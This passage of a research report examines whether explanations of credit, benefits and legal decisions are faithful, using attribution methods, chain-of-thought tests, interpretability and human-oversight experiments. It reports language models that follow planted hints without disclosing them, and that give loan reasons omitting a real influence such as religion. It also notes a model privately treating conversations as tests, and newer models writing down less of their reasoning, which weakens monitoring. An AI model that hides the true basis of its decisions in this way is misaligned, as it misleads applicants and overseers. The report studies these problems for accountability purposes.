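They argue that no combination is correct in general, because an explanation such as "unpaid debt" does not specify exactly what is being claimed. The tester has to work that out from the purpose of the refusal letter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, concluded more harshly in 2025 that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". But if the measures test different things, low agreement between them is weak evidence that they are unreliable.

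A tester can delete a debt from a file, but every file needs an income figure, even if it is zero, so the tester must replace the income with another figure for comparison. The results can differ depending on whether the replacement is zero, the average income or the lowest income that would pass.

*DocXEval* (2026) found such disagreements when it compared measures of faithfulness on models that read documents. One measure correlated moderately with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two did not correlate with any other. Results may differ for credit files, but an accurate scoring model does not guarantee good explanations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and a simpler removal method on 32 datasets. More accurate models did not always have better explanations, and the quality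 of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the data.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

US lenders must turn a model's output into a few principal reasons, which makes the adverse action notice a good place to see what these choices involve. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), and the company later applied for a patent on it. They presented it as a proposal, not as the bank's practice. It has four steps:

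1. Choose a reference file that the model would approve.
2. Combine inputs that measure much the same thing into one factor.
3. Use SHAP's rule to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues measure the gap in the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability.

A demonstration of the procedure used simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten inputs and a rule that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 25%. For one refused applicant, with a predicted chance of 29.4%, length of credit history accounted for 59% of the gap between the applicant and the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%. Those two factors would therefore be the reasons for the refusal.

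A second applicant shows why grouping matters. Three overlapping measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and length of credit history for 27%. Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would mention late payment twice and omit credit history. When the factors are grouped, late payment accounts for 76% and credit history for 30% (other factors are slightly negative), so the notice names both. But a group can be too vague to check. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, from which the applicant cannot tell whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

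Shanklin and colleagues used this procedure as their case study and examined two of its choices. One is the reference file. In the demonstration, the reference had the 75th-percentile value of each input and a predicted default chance of only 1.6%, far from the 25% cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, because the notice has to explain why the applicant did not pass, one of the methods in the official interpretations uses people who only just passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference. The percentages add up correctly whichever file the lender chooses, so a correct total is not evidence that the lender chose well.

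The other choice is how to treat joint effects, and they found no clear answer. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named problem. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

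A lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. This fails when an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting just one leaves the whole penalty in place, so the method attributes none of it to either factor. SHAP's averaging over orders handles this case better. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the averages still has to justify them given the notice's purpose.

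They also prove that, among notices of the same length, the procedure always picks the one that ranks highest on a particular faithfulness test, which measures the correlation between the fall in the model's score and the share of the named factors replaced. A lender that used the procedure and adopted this test would therefore always rank its own notice first. The result would confirm that the software had followed the procedure, but it would not be independent evidence that the notice gave the right reasons.

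### Different methods and repeated runs

Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in earlier work on six methods and four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5, but cautions against reading too much into such figures. Methods that use different reference files compute different quantities, so we should expect their results to differ. Disagreement indicates a fault only when the methods were supposed to compute the same quantity.

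In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a default model from 32,581 loan applications and ranked its inputs by average importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but two random rankings of the model's 17 inputs would share about six. The order agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could plausibly be chance. These rankings are averages over applicants, so they don't show how often the two methods would put different reasons in one person's letter. *XALIGN* (2026) found a narrower disagreement on German credit data. LIME and one version of SHAP gave several older age groups negative figures, while another version of SHAP put most of them close to zero.

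Rerunning one method on one decision is a cleaner test, because the question stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 people as the reference group. They then compared every pair of runs. The table gives their results for a neural network on two credit datasets:

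| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants tested | 198 | 9,000 |
| Pairs of runs with a different top input | 4.4% | 42.9% |
| Pairs of runs with a different top three | 28% | 49% |
| Applicants whose top input changed at least once in five runs | 8.1% | 67.7% |

The figures barely changed, but several inputs had nearly equal figures, so a small change was enough to reorder them. When a notice lists only the top few inputs, this reordering can change the reasons given. For one German applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with 94% probability, one run ranked the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

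These rates are for one type of neural network and a small reference sample. With 1,600 people in the sample, the rate of different top threes on the larger dataset fell from 49% to 19%. With 100 people, the rate ranged from 10% to 65% across five types of model and three ways of drawing the sample. Hwang and colleagues also tried a method that summarises the reference data into clusters. Its results were much more consistent, but they often differed from an explanation based on all the data. For a decision tree, the top three differed from that explanation 89% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

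A lender can avoid this randomness with the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure, which uses one fixed reference file and runs every combination of inputs. The researchers consider this practical for up to about 20 inputs. The procedure should give the same answer each time, but that answer still depends on the reference file. A lender can also make the output repeatable by fixing the random number that picks the sample, but it is then reporting only one of many possible results.

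How the lender records an input can also affect the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a model's predictions for the same 120 people in a census dataset, first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into bands. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between repeats. Grouping changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class and had a large change in SHAP's figure for age. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. This does not contradict Hwang and colleagues, because Patel used the same random draws before and after the grouping, so most of the sampling noise cancelled out.

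On the two smaller of their four datasets, including German Credit, Hwang and colleagues generally found that retraining the model with a different random start changed the explanations more than a new reference sample did. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model to classify human rights cases, both with and without a step meant to reduce bias. Accuracy and measured fairness stayed about the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. An operator that has tested the explanations for one version of a model therefore needs to test them again for the next, even if the new version performs just as well.

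### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to rank explanation methods by how well they fit the Act. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised all of them after checking the literature. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each article of the Act requires.

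In the test for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, explanations had to name all the inputs that matter and no others, remain stable and be short. Resistance to manipulation counted for half. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to guide a set of rules, at 0.67.

The legal part of this is an interpretation, since Article 86 does not mention stability or any other technical measure. A bank might satisfy it with a well-written letter based on a low-ranked method, and a page of SHAP figures might not be enough.

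The technical marks affect the ranking even more. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability, reasoning that its figures are usually stable for a fixed model and input. Hwang and colleagues' reruns cast doubt on that for SHAP with small samples. Sovrano and colleagues gave Anchors 1 because its search is random. If sampled SHAP also got 1, the same formula would give it 0.67, and five methods would score between 0.67 and 0.68. Exact SHAP may deserve the higher mark, but a lender would have to show that it uses the exact version. Sovrano and colleagues found that their ranking was not sensitive to the legal weights, but they did not vary the marks.

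A high score on these tests does not prove compliance. The scores apply to explanation methods rather than individual explanations, so a lender can use the top-ranked method with a badly chosen reference file and still get a poor explanation. A provider can also produce explanations that conceal the model's real grounds for a decision.

### A passed test in a dispute over one decision

If our applicant disputes the refusal, the lender may produce a report that its explanation, "unpaid debt", scored well on comprehensiveness. The report is good evidence that the refusal depended on the debt if the lender ran the test on this applicant's file, using the version of the model that refused them. A high average over thousands of other applicants is much weaker evidence. In Hwang and colleagues' German data, the typical applicant had three inputs that ranked in the top three in at least four of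 the five runs, but the applicant with the 94% rating had none.

The raw outputs would be more useful to a court than the measure. A judge can see from the scores with and without each problem that the debt was necessary but not enough, without choosing between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To defend leaving the short residence off the notice, the lender would have to run the same tests on it and justify how the joint effect was divided.

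A reason can be real even if removing it doesn't change the score. Suppose a lender takes off 50 points for either of two problems, one of them debt, and no more for both. If an applicant has both, removing the debt doesn't change the score, but keeping only the debt still takes off the full 50 points. An invented reason such as "insufficient income", which the example model does not use, has no effect in either test. The tester should therefore try both removing a reason and keeping only that reason before calling it false, and should try other combinations if the model has many inputs.

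An explanation can pass the test even if the decision was inaccurate or unlawful. For example, if the model took points off someone's score for a debt owed by another person with the same name, an explanation citing that debt would pass. The result would still prove that the disputed entry made the difference to the decision.

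## Tests of language models' stated reasons and inner workings

A language model can read an application, recommend a decision and write the refusal letter, so there may be no separate method that calculates the reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. An applicant can read the letter and the chain of thought without technical training, but the model produced both the same way it produced the decision, so somebody has to test whether they describe what the decision depended on.

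A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, computing each from all the text so far, so its written reasoning can influence the answer that follows. But the reasoning need not include every fact that influenced the answer. A model may write "unpaid debt" in a refusal letter because the phrase is common in such letters, whether or not the debt affected this decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, the text may leave out information the model used. The reasoning can also come too late to affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

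### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. They planted hints in questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter form of the test. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly, adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and leaves the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. A second model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The result is a ratio:

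disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 200 answers and the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 30 of them, the disclosure rate is 15%. The rate excludes questions where the hint had no effect, so it does not measure how often hints change the model's answers.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found that the rate at which models disclosed the hints was often below 20%. Rewarding correct answers in training improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's chain of thought can catch unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

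Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and checks whether the rest of the answer follows them. If it does, the written reasoning constrains the answer, although that reasoning may still be incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work finding that reasoning tends to be more faithful on tasks the model could not do without it. A model may be able to assess a routine credit file without written reasoning, so the reasoning it gives there may be less faithful.

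### Changing one fact in a loan file

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues changed facts that real files contain. They gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 résumés and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, a language model looked at 30 files and proposed facts that might influence decisions. Software then made two versions of each file, one with the fact and one without it, and the researchers compared the decisions. They reported a fact as an unmentioned influence if it passed two tests:

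- it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance could explain, after a correction for the number of facts tried
- the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another, although the two files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation cited religion. The stated reason for the refusal was an insurmountable debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have looked reasonable in a letter. Across all the loan files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

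| Fact changed in the loan file | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Rise in approvals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, stated or suggested by a name | Minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | Minority | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| English proficiency | Proficient | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Tone of the application | Formal | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Gender | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |

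A shift of this size is good evidence of a pattern but weak evidence about one applicant. Judging by the religion figures, roughly 350 of the 2,500 applications changed outcome, about 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against it. Some of those changes were probably random, since a language model can give different answers to the same file and the researchers ran each version only once. To investigate a single refusal, a tester would have to run both versions many times. If the model refused the original file in 70 of 100 runs and the altered one in 20, the fact that was altered raised the chance of refusal by 50 percentage points, but that would not prove that this refusal depended on it.

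The method missed 15% of the hidden preferences that the researchers gave one model, but it did not flag any of the preferences that the model stated openly. Altered files can differ in more than the intended fact, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed facts. The test also uses a generous definition of citing a fact, which includes dismissing it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant to lending. If its decision depended on one of them anyway, that explanation would be false, but the test would still count it as disclosure.

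QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training. The models in the study are older than those on sale in late 2026, but newer ones may write down less of what they compute. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

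### True reasons that do not help the applicant

When an agency decides with fixed rules and uses a language model only to explain the result, the true reasons are known exactly, so a tester can check the explanation against them. Arunkumar V (2026) ran this check in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* and found that a correct reason can still leave the person without a workable next step.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact is enough to bar it. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused, because of the home.

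Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation gives recourse if some change to the facts it cites would produce an approval without changing what the person is asking for. It does so exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no facts from one of the reasons, the facts in that reason stay the same and still guarantee refusal.

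The example lender refuses only people who have both an unpaid debt and a short residence. The two facts together form one reason for refusal, so a letter that cites either one tells the applicant what to change to get approved. If a lender refuses people for either problem alone, an applicant with both is refused for two separate reasons, and the letter must cite both.

The experiment covered 20 models and seven sets of rules, three for US benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of the seven, a single correct reason was almost never enough when several applied. On refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse depended heavily on the model:

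- 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters
- 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion
- 92% to 99% for models from Anthropic and OpenAI

The last group averaged 84% on refusals with four or more separate reasons. These runs used little reasoning effort. With more effort, three of the models scored 78%, 88% and 93% on those cases.

Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. Without access to the rules, the strongest open model's rate on the housing cases fell from 100% to 15%. An operator that asks a model to explain another system's decision without giving it the rules may therefore get little more than a guess.

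These rates are generous because an explanation counts as giving recourse if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it doesn't suggest. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, making exactly the changes they proposed led to approval for only 8% to 56% of the explanations. Nobody manually checked the software that extracted the proposed changes.

Some applicants are refused because of facts they could not reasonably change, such as citizenship, so no advice would work for them. In the three benefit programmes, this was true of between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons. These are shares of all the combinations that the rules allow, not of real applicants. It would be useful to tell these applicants that no change would help, but the experiment did not measure whether models write letters that do so.

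Arunkumar V also asked three language models to judge the explanations. The models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, and their ratings barely distinguished those that gave recourse from those that did not. When asked whether acting on an explanation would work, the best model was almost always right. An agency that uses one model to review another's letters should therefore ask it whether acting on the explanation in each letter would work.

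### Justifications with missing steps

A letter can also reach the right outcome on incomplete grounds. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that missed its deadline but had a valid waiver, and was rejected because the policy did not cover the loss. One justification cited the missed deadline and overlooked the waiver, while another recognised the waiver and cited the lack of coverage. A test that scored only the decision would mark both correct.

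Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six open models on policy, contract, regulation and basketball-transaction cases. A justification counted as complete if it used the right rules, stated every required condition, supported each with evidence, combined them correctly and matched the decision. On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete justifications, and the share ranged from 24.8% to 76.7% across the models.

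This standard is stricter than many letters need. If one failed condition settles the case, a justification that stops there is valid, but it counts as incomplete if the reference requires more. Removing the check on how conditions combine lowered the average only to 35.7%. Explicitly asking for every condition and rule reduced the gap by about one to two percentage points, far less than a similar instruction did in Arunkumar V's study. The two studies measure different things, since citing one fact from each reason can be enough for recourse but not for completeness.

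Existing software was poor at detecting incomplete justifications. Zhao and colleagues measured how often 18 evaluators would rank a complete justification above an incomplete one when both decisions were correct. The best evaluator scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on examples of both kinds of justification reached 69%, which is still too low to rely on for individual letters.

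### Checking a benefits notice against the statute

Formal logic can replace the evaluator's judgement with a calculation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) applies it to CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translated the eligibility regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and put the agency's explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver program then checked whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome could all be true together.

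In one case, the agency ended benefits for a person living alone because their gross income of $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits) exceeded the $2,082 limit. The solver found the notice consistent with the regulation. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule as its source.

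Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla repeated this with 50 cases from state appeal hearings, testing each with its original outcome and with the outcome reversed. The solver classified about 98% of them correctly. It was less precise at identifying the conflicting provisions, with scores from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

The reversed outcomes were blatant contradictions, so the experiment does not show whether the system would catch a misread exception or an ignored deduction in a real notice. The same model also translated both the regulations and the explanation, so if it misunderstood a rule the same way both times, the translations would agree and the solver would not detect the error. *Know Your Limits* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such translations. On legal inferences, solvers and language models often disagreed, and the solvers frequently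 had too little information to reach a conclusion.

If an explanation fails the check, the stated justification does not support the outcome, but the person may still have been ineligible. Passing the check does not show what caused the decision. The housing explanation that mentioned only assets would pass, because excess assets bar an applicant.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) proposes using logic to make the decision itself. A language model drafts the eligibility rules, and software compiles them into formulas that decide each case. The same facts then always produce the same result, even after the language model changes. This doesn't guarantee that the rules are correct. If the model wrote a rule incorrectly, every applicant affected by it would get the same wrong answer, as happened with the coding errors in Arkansas.

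### Looking inside the model

A tester who has the model's weights can examine what happens between the file and the decision. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number called its activation, multiplies it by a list of numbers fixed in training, and adds the result to the running state that later layers use. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as the applicant being a woman. A circuit is a group of neurons or features that carry out a step in the computation.

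To test whether gender affected a loan decision, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run pairs of files that differ only in gender.
2. Find neurons or features whose activity differs within the pairs.
3. Switch them off, or replace their activity with that from the other file.
4. See whether the decision changes.
5. Do the same to unrelated neurons, in case any disturbance would have had that effect.

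The first two steps show only that the model represents gender. The later steps test whether that representation affects the outcome, since the model might not use it. Karvonen and Marks did similar work on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Arcuschin and colleagues cite it as confirming that models' internal representations of demographic groups cause biases like those their own study measured from outside the models.

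Researchers can also train a model to translate another model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the activity and a second to reconstruct it from the description. The descriptions revealed users' gender or occupation where the model could infer them from context. They also indicated when Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without stating this in its output. But training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which doesn't ensure that a person can trust the descriptions, so each one is still a post-hoc explanation that needs checking. The researchers used other methods to confirm their case studies.

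### How readable single neurons are

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For years, most researchers had believed that individual neurons were too muddled to study. Cammarata argued that the field had been misled by cases such as a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

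Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentage depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to steam engines could count as having one job or two.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open Llama model seems to represent unrelated concepts when judged by the texts that activate it, but it added "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did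 not mention "John", so an auditor who relied on that description would have missed what the neuron adds to the output.

The same researchers tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training also helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden. A lender that adapts a general model to its own files could use this comparison to look for unwanted changes.

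### From readable neurons to one decision

Knowing what most neurons do is not enough to explain why a model refused one applicant, partly because so many neurons are involved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter much at a time. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A decision with a page of reasoning involves hundreds of tokens, each with its own set of neurons.

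*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes connections that look important in the model's weights but are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Two components can have a strong connection but never be active together on real text. A diagram drawn from the weights to explain a decision could therefore include connections that played no part in it.

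Models also often have several routes to the same output. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. If switching off a neuron for gender leaves a refusal unchanged, gender may still have affected it by another route. Changing the gender in the file and running the model again tests all the routes together.

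The largest laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted towards questions with more immediate uses, including what drove particular cases of unwanted behaviour. Such questions are closer to what a court would ask about a refusal, although few outsiders could get the access that a company has when investigating its own model.

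### What each kind of test could prove in court

| | Changing facts and rerunning the model | Examining and altering its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The stored file and instructions, and a way to run the deciding version | The same, plus the weights and the means to record and change activity |
| Cost | Perhaps a hundred runs or more for one file; up to 5,000 responses per fact in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan tests | Specialist work on each question, with no standard procedure |
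| What it could prove | How far a fact changes the chance of refusal, and whether the stated reasons omit it | That the model represented an unstated fact, and that changing this representation altered the output |
| Main gap | The route by which the fact had its effect | Whether the explanation covers all the important routes |

An operator that rents a closed model can usually test the model's stated reasons but needs the supplier's help to test its inner workings. Either result applies only to the version tested.

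In a dispute about a US adverse action notice, rerunning the model with changed inputs gives more direct evidence than examining its inner workings, and a judge can follow it without knowing how the model works internally. If removing the debt hardly changes the chance of refusal but changing the applicant's name does, the lender will struggle to defend "unpaid debt" as the principal reason, provided the tester has also tried combinations of problems, as with a scoring model.

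Evidence from inside the model would be most useful where outside tests leave a dispute open. If changing an applicant's name reverses a decision, the operator might argue that the new name also suggested a different language or nationality. An expert would have a good answer if they could show that changing only the model's representation of ethnicity reversed the decision. That would still not establish a discriminatory purpose under the US Constitution, because purpose depends on why officials adopted the system.

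None of the systems in the court cases described earlier was a language model, so those cases offer little guide to how judges would treat expert testimony about a model's inner workings. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists Robodebt, Michigan and Idaho among the cases in which challengers had full access and succeeded, but the decisive evidence in those three was documents, data and readable formulas. An expert who relied on particular neurons would have to explain how they chose them and show that switching off the same number of unrelated neurons would have left the refusal in place.

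## Experiments on whether people can use explanations and correct decisions

A faithful explanation helps correct a wrong decision only if somebody spots the mistake and acts on it. The law mostly leaves this to a human reviewer, as with the GDPR's right to human intervention, or to the person affected, who may contest the result. Researchers can test how well people spot and correct mistakes by giving them decisions for which the correct answer is known.

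### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong advice from the system, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting correct advice. An experiment should therefore measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if most of the advice is correct, people score better by agreeing more often.

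Mishra, Holstein and colleagues measured both rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars but did not deal in them professionally. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 car advertisements were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose advertisements so that 75% of the advice was right. Half the participants saw written explanations with the advice and half did not. Half of each group also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

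| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points because people accepted more advice, most of which was right. The explanations did not help people recognise wrong advice, and the separate verdicts made them significantly worse at catching errors. Participants followed the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had made sure that advice was no more likely to be correct in those cases. Accuracy was between 62% and 67% for all four combinations of displays, which is lower than if participants had accepted all the advice.

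Whether such a display helps depends on how often the system is right:

accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *o*

Here *r* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* is the share of right outputs that people accept, and *o* is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. When *r* is 75%, the separate verdicts raise accuracy by about two points. But *r* may be much lower among contested cases, as in Idaho, where reviewers raised 62% of the care budgets they looked at. If *r* were 38% and reviewers behaved like the participants in this experiment, the same display would lower accuracy by about two points.

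Earlier experiments suggested that explanations encourage agreement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations did not make people more accurate than seeing only the system's answer and its confidence. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

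Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose. Distraction may be one reason. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, and participants accepted about as many recommendations as before.

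The form of the explanation also matters. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which a participant's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. Participants with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when given a text explanation. Bar charts misled those with experience most often, with participants switching 59.0% of the time.

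### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes some studies in which people with AI explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This likely happens only when the explanation lets a person verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the idea with mazes. Solving a hard maze takes effort, but checking a highlighted route is easy, and explanations reduced overreliance when they reduced the effort of checking enough to make it worthwhile.

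A SHAP figure for "unpaid debt" shows a loan officer how the model used the debt, but not whether the debt belongs to the applicant. With a link to the original record, the officer might see that the date of birth doesn't match the applicant's and could then correct the file.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that checks whether a debt collector's case meets each legal requirement and cites the relevant passages in the court file. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant.

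Students who had the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it, and they worked 25.9% faster. They relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences could be due to chance. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it.

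This experiment had no group that saw the recommendations without citations, so it does not isolate the effect of the citations. Its questions also had answers in the file, such as the date of the last payment. When a system predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, the officer can check only the facts behind the prediction, because the outcome is not recorded anywhere.

The students also had better conditions than real court staff. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on average. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Even without the assistant, the students rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. This suggests that human review can be much weaker in practice than in an experiment, although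 it is not a controlled comparison of working conditions.

### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public first acted as applicants. They did sums to represent job performance and decided how much money to return to a lender to represent repaying a loan.

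The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They worked under one of three conditions:

- no AI recommendation (460 people)
- a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality (474 people)
- a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans (477 people)

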